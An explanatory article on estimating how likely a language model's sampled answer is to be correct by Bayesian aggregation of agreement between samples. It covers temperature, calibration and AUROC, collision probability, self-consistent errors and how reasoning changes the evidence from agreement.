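# Bayesian Aggregation of Agreement Between Sampled Answers as a Measure of Confidence

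## Sampled answers, correctness and confidence

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and it can give different replies to the same question. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a quiz question about which city had Zeus as its patron god. Three runs of a model might produce "Olympia", a full sentence that also names Olympia, and "Corinth". Someone without a reference book may want to judge from these replies how likely "Olympia" is to be correct. Two of the three replies name it, which seems to be some evidence that it is correct, but it is not obvious how much.

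Bayesian aggregation estimates the probability that a sampled answer is correct. It starts from how often the model is right in general, then treats the answer's similarity to each of the other answers as evidence. *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method under that name, as one of several ways to turn similarities into confidence.

### Why the answers differ

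A model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. An early draw can largely determine the rest of the reply. For example, a reply that begins with "Cor" will very probably end as "Corinth". A sampled answer is one complete output drawn this way. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason at length before replying, and counts each full run, including its reasoning and final answer, as one sample.

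The temperature setting controls how random each draw is. In effect, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but a little variation between replies remains, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*.

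A model that slightly favours "Corinth" will give a mixture of answers at temperature 1 and almost nothing but "Corinth" near 0, even though it has the same information about Zeus in both cases. Ten matching answers are therefore weaker evidence at a low temperature than at a high one.

Users of the newest commercial models often cannot choose the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the setting from their requests unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit it. These models can still give different answers to repeated requests, but the provider controls how much the answers vary. Bhattacharjya and colleagues sampled at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and researchers could not repeat that design on GPT-6 Astra.

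### What counts as correct

The probability that an answer is correct is defined only if every answer is either correct or incorrect. Bhattacharjya and colleagues assume that each question has a reference answer, and that a rule compares the model's answer with it and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. For database tasks, in which the model turns a question into a query, they run the model's query and the reference query and check whether the results match. For question answering and summaries they use Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They count an answer to a question as correct if it scores above 0.5, and a summary if it scores above 0.3. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, instead had another model, GPT-5.1,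 judge each answer given the question and the reference.

Each of these rules only approximates correctness. If the reference answer to the Zeus question is "Olympia" and the sampled answer is an eight-word sentence that names Olympia, the two texts share one word. The usual form of Rouge-L, which balances the share of the answer's words that match against the share of the reference's words that match, is then about 0.22, so the rule marks a correct answer as wrong. A method fitted to such labels estimates the chance that an answer passes the rule, which is close to the chance that it is correct only when the rule labels answers accurately.

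For some questions, no yes-or-no label exists, or somebody has to impose one. Lin and colleagues ask when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game was played in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season, so both years are defensible, and a reference list that contains only one of them marks the other as wrong. People sometimes disagree about the right label even after discussing the case. Open-ended requests, such as one for a poem or for advice, have no reference answer, so Bayesian aggregation has nothing to estimate, however closely the sampled answers agree.

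### Confidence in an answer, uncertainty about a question

From here on, confidence means the estimated probability that a particular answer is correct. Uncertainty measures how widely the model's answers to a question spread. Lin and colleagues write confidence as C(x, y), which depends on the question x and the answer y, and uncertainty as U(x), which depends on the question alone. Semantic entropy, a well-known measure of uncertainty, measures the spread of sampled answers over groups that share a meaning.

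Suppose ten runs of the Zeus question give "Olympia" seven times and "Corinth" three times. The question has a single uncertainty, but the two answers should have different confidences, since at most one of them matches the reference. A person deciding whether to trust a reply needs its confidence, which Lin and colleagues found to be more reliable than uncertainty for predicting whether a given response was correct.

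*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some researchers distinguish low confidence from uncertainty, while many use the terms interchangeably. Wang and Zhang convert uncertainty scores into confidence scores with a transformation that reverses their ranking. This does little harm in their experiments on such scores, because those experiments evaluate one answer per question. But the converted scores would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question, such as "Olympia" and "Corinth", because both would get the same score.

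### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

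Suppose one box in ten in a warehouse contains broken glass. When shaken, 80% of the boxes with broken glass rattle, and so do 20% of the others. A worker picks a box, shakes it, and it rattles. The prior odds that it contains broken glass are 1/9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the posterior odds are 4/9. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is (4/9)/(13/9) = 4/13, or about 0.31. Counting gives the same result. Among 100 boxes, 8 with broken glass and 18 others would rattle, and 8/26 is about 0.31. The rattle roughly triples the probability of broken glass, but that probability is still below one half.

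If the worker shakes the same box again and it rattles again, the second rattle adds almost no evidence. Whatever made the box rattle the first time is still inside it, so a second rattle was almost certain. Multiplying by 4 again, which gives odds of 16/9 and a probability of 0.64, would therefore be a mistake. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid under conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the box is broken, one piece of evidence doesn't help us predict the next. Bayesian aggregation multiplies one likelihood ratio for each similarity score, so it makes this assumption for every score.

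### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two largely unrelated ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers, so about 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. Some papers, including *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), call it failure prediction. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

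Suppose a method assigns confidences to ten answers to ten questions, five of them correct. The correct answers get 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and the wrong ones get 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. The correct answer has the higher confidence in all 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 1. Yet the average confidence is 0.945, while only half the answers are correct. Someone who keeps the five answers with the highest confidence gets all the correct ones, but someone who acts on every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 acts on all ten and is wrong five times.

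AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the wrong answer at 0.94 had scored 0.955, it would have ranked above one correct answer, and the AUROC would drop to 24/25, or 0.96. Halving every score would not change the AUROC. Scores can also be well calibrated but fail to separate correct answers from wrong ones. If all ten answers had a confidence of 0.5, calibration over the group would be perfect, but the AUROC, with ties counted as half, would be 0.5.

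Bhattacharjya and colleagues compared Bayesian aggregation with simply averaging each answer's similarity scores, using Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of chat conversations. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.63, so they separated correct from incorrect summaries equally well. But Bayesian aggregation had a calibration error of 0.322, compared with 0.045 for the average (0 is perfect). Bhattacharjya and colleagues suspect that the conditional independence assumption is the cause, which would mean the method counts overlapping evidence more than once.

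### Why use only the outputs

Sampling is an expensive way to get a confidence score, since ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, but it needs only the answers. Wang and Zhang point out that many commercial providers withhold the model's internal numbers. The rule that removes temperature from requests to GPT-6 Astra also removes token probabilities, although Google Cloud documents a setting that returns the log probability of each token the model chose. Of the 27 confidence methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares, 16 need access to the model's internals.

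The alternatives are these:

- **Token probabilities.** Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, so ten tokens at 0.9 each come to only 0.35, however many other phrasings would have made the same claim.
- **Asking the model.** The user has the model state its own confidence, usually as a percentage, which is cheap and needs only the output.
- **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to tell correct answers from wrong ones, which takes both access to those states and labelled examples.

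In 2023 Xiong and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4, when asked for their confidence, mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, well above their accuracy. In Wang and Zhang's 2026 results, the quality of stated confidence depends heavily on the model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the small model Qwen3-4B was right about 26% of the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.64. GPT-5-mini's had an error of 0.12 on the same questions and an AUROC of 0.83, higher than any of the eleven sampling methods tested on that model. Averaged over four models and three sets of questions, however, the sampling methods did better, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.78, compared with 0.72 for asking the model in the same way, with one run per question. There is therefore a fair case for sampling over asking the model, but for some strong models it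 is weaker than the older literature suggests.

### The procedure in order

Bhattacharjya and colleagues describe three stages: draw samples, compare them in pairs, and aggregate the similarities. The Bayesian version also has to learn its parameters from labelled examples.

1. Collect a modest set of questions with reference answers, similar to the questions the model will face in use.
2. Draw several sampled answers to each question.
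3. Compute a similarity score, from 0 to 1, for every pair of answers to the same question. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and each answer takes part in nine of them.
4. Label every answer correct or wrong. The share of correct answers becomes the prior, p0. Then compare the similarity scores of correct answers with those of wrong ones. If the two sets look alike, agreement is not evidence for this model and this task, and there is no point in going on.
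5. For a new question, draw and compare answers with the same settings as before. Multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each of an answer's similarity scores, and convert the result into a probability.
6. Measure calibration and AUROC on labelled questions that played no part in step 4, and correct the confidences if they turn out too high.

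## When agreement between answers is evidence of correctness

In Bayesian aggregation, a match between answers is evidence of correctness only if correct answers match others more often than wrong answers do. Philosophers who study testimony have long argued that we should expect this of human reports. Their argument also applies to language models, but only under conditions that some models and questions don't meet.

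### Agreeing witnesses

Suppose one of 100 people committed a crime, and each is equally likely to be guilty. A witness names the culprit only 20% of the time, and otherwise names one of the 99 innocent people at random. When the first witness names John, the probability that he is guilty is 0.2. If a second witness, who has not spoken to the first, also names John, the probability rises to 0.86. A third such witness raises it to 0.99. Each witness is usually wrong, but mistaken witnesses have 99 names to choose from and so rarely choose the same one.

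The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement between reports is evidence of their truth, because "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). He compared agreement without truth-telling to drawing repeatedly from a very large number of marbles and getting the only white one every time. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) identifies two conditions in Lewis's argument, that the reports are independent and that each is at least slight evidence by itself.

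Independence here usually means conditional independence. Witnesses who have discussed the case don't have it, because they have influenced one another. Runs of a language model don't influence one another this way, because the software makes fresh random draws for each run. But all the runs come from one model, with the same training and misconceptions.

Shared misconceptions can stop agreement from being evidence of correctness, even if no witness copies another. Suppose that each witness is right 20% of the time, and that half of all mistaken witnesses name the same well-known thief, who is innocent. Two mistaken witnesses then agree about a quarter of the time. A second witness matches a correct first witness 20% of the time, and matches a mistaken one 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the time. If we hear only that the two witnesses agree, and not whom they named, we learn nothing about whether they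 are right.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses can establish a claim even when no single report supports it. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that this cannot happen under conditional independence, and Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) gave a more general proof. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a report that is no evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times leaves the odds unchanged. For example, if the second witness picks one of the 100 names at random, the chance of a match is 1% whether the first witness was right or wrong.

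Poston accepts the proof but disputes what it means for everyday reasoning. He describes a shadow he saw one night, his toddler saying something like "snake", and his six-year-old's apparently make-believe remark about a snake. None of these alone changed his mind, but together they made him search the house, and he found a snake. In his view, noticing that reports fit together can make each of them relevant. Similarly, agreement between a language model's answers can change a user's estimate of how reliable the model is on a particular question, which the user rarely knows in advance.

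Agreement is also more striking when the claim is specific. Olsson compares two witnesses who both say that Steve committed a robbery with two who both say that Steve, Martin or David did. Both pairs agree completely, but the first pair's agreement is more remarkable. Likewise, a match on a seven-digit number is usually stronger evidence than a match on "yes". The number is very improbable before anyone reports it, but this alone is no reason to distrust the report. McGrew's *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* makes this point about a witness who reports the result of a fair lottery.

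In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann object to definitions of coherence that ignore its role in justifying beliefs. They link their own measure to how confident we should be in what a set of reports claims. For two sampled answers, a likelihood ratio directly links agreement to confidence that the shared answer is correct.

### The likelihood ratio of one match

For a question with a single correct answer, let t be the probability that the model answers it correctly in one run. The prior p0 is the average of t over many questions. The collision probability C is the chance that two independently drawn wrong answers are the same. If 50% of the wrong answers are "12", 30% are "15" and 20% are "20", then C is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

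Now compare one sampled answer with a second:

- If the first answer is correct, the second matches it only by being correct too, which has probability t.
- If the first answer is wrong, the second matches it only by being wrong, with probability 1 − t, and by being the same wrong answer, with probability C. The chance of a match is (1 − t)C.

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

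likelihood ratio of a match = t / ((1 − t)C)

In the original witness example, t is 0.2 and C is 1/99, so the ratio is 24.75. This ratio raises the odds from 0.25 to 6.19, which corresponds to the probability of 0.86 given above.

The table shows three cases. In the second and third, t = 0.3 represents a hard question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured the values of C in these two cases for one model on mathematics problems, without reasoning in the second case and with reasoning in the third.

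| t | C | Chance of a match if correct | Chance of a match if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability correct after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 15 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.379 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.509 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

In the first case, one match raises the probability that the answer is correct from 0.6 to 0.96. In the second, it barely changes the probability. In the third, a match lowers the probability, because wrong answers match more often than correct ones. A mismatch therefore raises it slightly, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.644, or about 1.09.

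A match is evidence of correctness when t > (1 − t)C, or equivalently t > C/(1 + C). The model has to be right more than 9% of the time when C = 0.1, more than 27% when C = 0.379, and more than 34% when C = 0.509. Since C cannot exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 50%, so a match is evidence of correctness on any question that the model gets right more often than wrong.

Random guessing gives a ratio of exactly 1, as Huemer's proof implies. On a question with four options, a guesser has t = 1/4 and C = 1/3, and (1/4)/(3/4 × 1/3) = 1. C cannot fall below 1/3 for any model on such a question, because there are only three wrong options.

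The formula applies to one match on one question and assumes that the comparison counts differently worded versions of the same answer as a match. Combining several matches also requires conditional independence, which sampled answers often violate.

### Comparing correct answers with the rest

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested whether correct answers really are more similar to other answers. They distinguished three hypotheses:

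- Sim-Correct: a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than a wrong answer is.
- Sim-Separate: correct answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- Sim-Any: a correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Only Sim-Any is directly useful for estimating confidence, because applying the other two requires already knowing which answers are correct. It is also the easiest to violate. Suppose a question has one correct answer, and any two answers either match or don't. Sim-Correct is then true by definition, since correct answers match each other and never match wrong ones. Sim-Separate holds unless all wrong answers are the same. Sim-Any holds only if t is greater than (1 − t)C, which is the condition for a match to be evidence of correctness.

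Xiao and colleagues used eight datasets: three for question answering, two for summarising documents, and three for turning requests into database queries. They sampled 30 answers to each item, five at each of six temperatures. In most of their experiments, they scored similarity with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

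One question may not provide enough data for a statistical test, so the researchers divided each dataset at random into groups of questions. Within each group, they compared the similarity scores of correct and wrong answers using a t-test, which estimates how easily chance could produce the difference between two averages. A group supported the hypothesis if the correct answers had the higher average and the p-value was below 0.05. They repeated the division ten times and reported the share of groups that met both conditions. Smaller groups make the test harder to pass but are closer to the situation of a user with a single question.

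All three hypotheses held on average in all eight datasets, and the difference was largest for Sim-Correct. For Sim-Any, the average similarity of correct answers was higher by 0.22 on Natural Questions (factual questions) and by 0.15 on Spider (database requests). At least 60% of groups of about five questions passed on Natural Questions, and at least 80% of groups of about four passed on Spider. The effect was weaker for summaries, perhaps because two good summaries of a document can use quite different words.

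These results are good evidence that agreement is informative about correctness on average, but weaker evidence about any single question. Thirty answers make 435 pairs, and each answer appears in 29 of them, so the scores are not independent and the t-test overstates the amount of data. Pooling also mixes easy and hard questions. If the model answers one question correctly in nearly every run and gives many different wrong answers to another, correct answers will show much higher agreement in the pooled comparison. That difference helps a user decide which questions to trust the model on, but it does not establish that the more common of two answers to the same question is correct.

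On two of the three sets of database requests, all three hypotheses held less strongly for a model with extra training on such requests than for one given only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes wrong answers less varied, which would mean a higher C. Their comparison cannot confirm this because the two models also differed in origin. One was a version of DeepSeek with 33 billion parameters, and the other was Code Llama with 34 billion.

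### Errors that every sample repeats

A high collision probability is most harmful when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0 and, for each wrong answer, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, as judged by a model that checked whether answers implied each other.

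In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. But they made about as many self-consistent errors as small models did, or slightly more, where a self-consistent error is the same wrong answer repeated across samples. These errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow. Drawing more samples does not help with them, because if sixteen samples give the same wrong answer, a seventeenth very probably will too.

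Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods separated errors from correct answers. They built one test set in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which they all varied. On varied errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 and was below 0.5, worse than guessing, in six of the eight cases.

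Part of this drop comes from the test's design. In a self-consistent error, by definition, all the samples agree, so semantic entropy is about as low as it can be. Correct answers sometimes vary a little and so look less certain. Real questions produce a mixture of self-consistent and varied errors, and semantic entropy would do better on that mixture. Still, self-consistent errors are also harder to detect with probes of a model's internal states, which scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on varied errors but only between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

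Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often strong agreement is wrong. Fifty-three people in a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Ding defined agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common answer.

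On GPQA Diamond, the full-size GPT-4.1's answers agreed more than GPT-4.1 mini's, but their agreement was weaker evidence of correctness. GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those, compared with 52% of all cases. Strong agreement therefore raised the chance of being right only from 48% to 52%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For GPT-4.1 mini, strong agreement raised the chance from 52% to 64%, a ratio of about 1.6. When a separate group of participants told GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, strong agreement raised it from 58% to 72%, a ratio of about 1.9.

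Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA Diamond for every model and prompt that Ding compared. We would expect this from Lewis's argument, because an AIME question has 999 possible wrong answers and a GPQA question has only three.

Answers to four-option questions can also agree because of an option's position in the list. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 under each of two random orders. After shuffling, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for the full-size model. With so few questions, these falls could partly be chance. But the most common answer had the same content under every order for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with the full-size model. Both models also chose the letter D about 15% of the time, whichever option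 was there, compared with 25% for an even spread. A user can guard against this by shuffling the options between samples and comparing answers by content instead of letter.

Ding's data have some weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. In a smaller repetition with fixed versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, although both models were 48% accurate. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong reference answer, which makes confident errors look more common than they are. None of the GPT-4.1 models was trained in long reasoning, so these figures may not hold for models that were.

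### Reasoning on and off in the same model

Models with and without reasoning usually also differ in training and size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by testing Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. He sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, using versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

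The table gives his results for the smaller version. A problem counts as mostly wrong if fewer than half of its answers were correct.

| Benchmark | C, reasoning off | C, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
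| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

Reasoning raised the collision probability on all five benchmarks for both the smaller and larger versions. On MATH-500, the smaller version gave 522 different answers in total without reasoning and 339 with it. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the answers covered all the available options with and without reasoning, but reasoning concentrated the wrong answers on fewer of them.

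Reasoning makes the model more accurate, so the two modes get different problems wrong, and the problems it still gets wrong with reasoning may be ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where each mode gave at least two wrong answers. C was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. For the smaller version on MATH-500, C was 0.457 with reasoning and 0.374 without, based on 21 problems.

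The individual figures are uncertain. For the smaller version on MATH-500, the 95% interval for the difference in C runs from −0.04 to 0.29. The exact values of 0.379 and 0.509 therefore deserve little weight. The evidence for the effect is that it appears in every comparison.

Reasoning also makes errors rarer, which strengthens the evidence from a match, while the rise in C weakens it. Averaged over both versions and all five benchmarks, the share of problems that were mostly wrong fell from 37% to 14%, a factor of 2.7. On the hard question in the earlier table, t was 0.3 and the likelihood ratio was 1.13 without reasoning. With C at 0.509, t has to rise only to about 0.37 to restore that ratio. If reasoning raises t to 0.5, the ratio becomes 1.96, so a match is stronger evidence than it was without reasoning.

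Whether reasoning makes agreement more or less useful therefore depends on which of these two effects is larger. In Althoubi's data, agreement separated correct from wrong answers slightly worse with reasoning on. For the smaller version, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without, and on the other four benchmarks together it was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without. Agreement did better without reasoning on only three of the five individual benchmarks, so the disadvantage is small and inconsistent. A user of a reasoning model will see fewer errors, but those that remain are likely to repeat more often.

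### Samples from a second model

If one model's samples share its misconceptions, a natural remedy is to compare its answer with one from a different model. The likelihood ratio for a match has the same form, t₂ / ((1 − t₂)D), where t₂ is the probability that the second model is right and D is the probability that the two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

A second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. On the hard question with t = 0.3 and C = 0.509, a match within the first model had a ratio of 0.84. If a second model is equally accurate, with t₂ = 0.3, but makes different mistakes, with D = 0.1, a match between the models has a ratio of 4.3. If the models instead share most of their misconceptions and D = 0.7, the ratio is 0.61, which is lower than the ratio for a match within the first model.

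The evidence on how much models differ from each other is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the smaller Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also trained a classifier on a second model's internal states as it processed the first model's answers. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding this classifier to a probe of the first model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879 when the second model was Llama3.1-70B, and to 0.845 even when it was a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. This is evidence that other models contain information that the first one lacks.

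Ding found much more overlap between the errors of GPT-4.1 and those of three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got the same 15 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have matched on about 5, given how often each model chose each wrong letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could more easily be chance. All four models were wrong on six of the questions.

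These findings are compatible because the two studies counted different things. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those that the second model answered correctly. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and with four options, two wrong answers can easily match. D has to be measured for each pair of models and each task.

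Samples from a second model can reveal errors that only the first model makes, but not misconceptions that both models learned from similar training data. They also cannot correct a wrong reference answer. Disagreement between the models lowers confidence in the first model's answer but does not by itself establish which model is right. If the second model is much more accurate, it is usually better to use its answer than to treat that answer as evidence about the first model's.

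### Measuring t and C

A user can use labelled questions and the samples that Bayesian aggregation already requires to check whether agreement is evidence of correctness for a particular model and task. The prompt, temperature and reasoning setting should be the same ones the user will apply later, because changing any of them can change both t and C.

1. Divide the labelled questions into groups of similar difficulty. The grouping should use something the user will also know about new questions, such as their subject or the level of the exam they come from.
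2. Draw at least eight answers to each question and label each one correct or wrong. The share of correct answers in a group is the estimate of t.
3. For each question with at least two wrong answers, find the share of pairs of wrong answers that match. The average of these shares is the estimate of C, and is the measure Althoubi used.
4. Calculate t / ((1 − t)C) for each group. If it is close to 1 or below, agreement should not raise confidence in that group.

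For example, suppose three of the eight answers to a question are correct and the other five are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The five wrong answers make ten pairs, three of which match, so the estimate of C is 0.3. Adding up the squared share of each distinct wrong answer would give 0.44, which is too high because it counts each answer as matching itself.

Grouping questions by difficulty matters because an average over easy and hard ones can be badly misleading. Suppose half the questions are easy, with t = 0.9 and C = 0.1, and half are hard, with t = 0.3 and C = 0.509. The likelihood ratio of a match is 90 on the easy questions and 0.84 on the hard ones. Across all questions, a correct answer matches another answer 75% of the time and a wrong one 31% of the time, so the ratio is 2.4. Putting the average t of 0.6 and the average C of 0.30 into the formula would give 4.9, about twice the true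 value. The user can also guard against this error by counting matches directly and dividing the share of other answers that match a correct answer by the share that match a wrong one.

For a user who cannot tell easy questions from hard ones, 2.4 is the appropriate ratio. Agreement is then evidence of correctness mainly because it suggests that the question is easy. One match raises the probability that an answer is correct from 0.6 to 0.78. But if the user later applies the method only to hard questions, it will still assign matching answers a confidence of 0.78, although only 27% of them are correct.

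Estimating C takes more questions than estimating t, especially for an accurate model. With reasoning on, the smaller version of Qwen3 gave two or more wrong answers to only 25 of the 500 problems in MATH-500. At that rate, only about five of 100 labelled questions could be used to estimate C. The user would then need many more questions or harder ones, and harder ones are a good substitute only if they resemble those the model will get wrong in use.

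## Drawing the samples and scoring their similarity

The values of t and C depend on how the user samples answers and which answers count as the same. A low temperature makes two wrong answers more likely to match, and two correct answers are less likely to match if the comparison treats "sixth" and "6th" as different. The user therefore has to choose the sampling settings and the similarity measure before fitting the model.

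### How many answers to draw

Each extra sample reduces the error less than the one before. Suppose that, in the long run, half of a model's answers would match the one being scored. With 10 random answers, the share that match has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.16. The standard error falls to 0.09 with 30 answers and 0.05 with 100. Going from 10 answers to 30 triples the computation but removes less than half of the error.

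Bhattacharjya and colleagues draw 30 answers to each question. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, draw 10 for models that issue commands to other software. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, tried every number from 1 to 15 on trivia questions and found that random sampling improved gradually with more samples. They report in an appendix that results on multiple-choice science questions plateaued at two samples, probably because there are so few possible answers.

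### At which temperatures

If the sampling temperature is too low, every answer is the same, so agreement is uninformative. If it is too high, the answers disagree even on questions the model can answer correctly. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) concludes that the temperature needs only to fall between these extremes.

Bhattacharjya and colleagues draw five answers at each of six temperatures (0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5) instead of choosing a single value. They also restrict each draw to the 20 most likely tokens (top-k) and, among those, to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7 (top-p). The top-p limit can exclude tokens even at high temperatures. In the earlier example, three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. If the software applies the temperature first, as usual,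 the top token alone exceeds 0.7 at temperatures 0.25 and 0.5, so the software always picks it. At the four higher temperatures, it chooses between the top two, so the third token never appears.

Xiao and colleagues compared three ways of sampling answers to factual questions: a fixed temperature of 0.25, one answer at each of many temperatures, and several answers at each of several temperatures. Both methods that mixed temperatures produced a larger gap in similarity between correct and wrong answers than the fixed temperature did. However, 0.25 is a weak baseline because it produces so little variety, and the comparison doesn't show whether mixing temperatures beats a fixed temperature of 1.

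*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) argues for one answer per temperature, because repeated draws at a few temperatures yield too many similar outputs. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz found that the best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but that most of this advantage disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to the number of samples. An even spread of temperatures did only slightly worse than a tuned temperature, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who cannot tune. But they measured how often at least one of several answers is correct, and a setting that does well on that measure may not be good for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

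*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* provides more direct evidence in its appendix, which tests six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7 with two small models and two sets of questions. When the score was an answer's average dissimilarity to the samples, the best temperature was different for each of the four combinations of model and question set (0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2). These values are only a rough guide for Bayesian aggregation, because the researchers reweighted the samples to undo the effect of temperature and Bayesian aggregation does not.

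Users of a model with a fixed temperature, such as gpt-5-mini at 1, have to draw all their answers at that one setting.

### Which answers to score

In their main experiment, Bhattacharjya and colleagues assign confidences only to the 15 answers from the three lower temperatures, because those from the higher temperatures are less accurate and a user would not consider them. They still use the other 15 as evidence, so each answer that receives a confidence has similarity scores with all 29 other answers. This takes 330 comparisons instead of the 435 needed to assign confidences to all 30.

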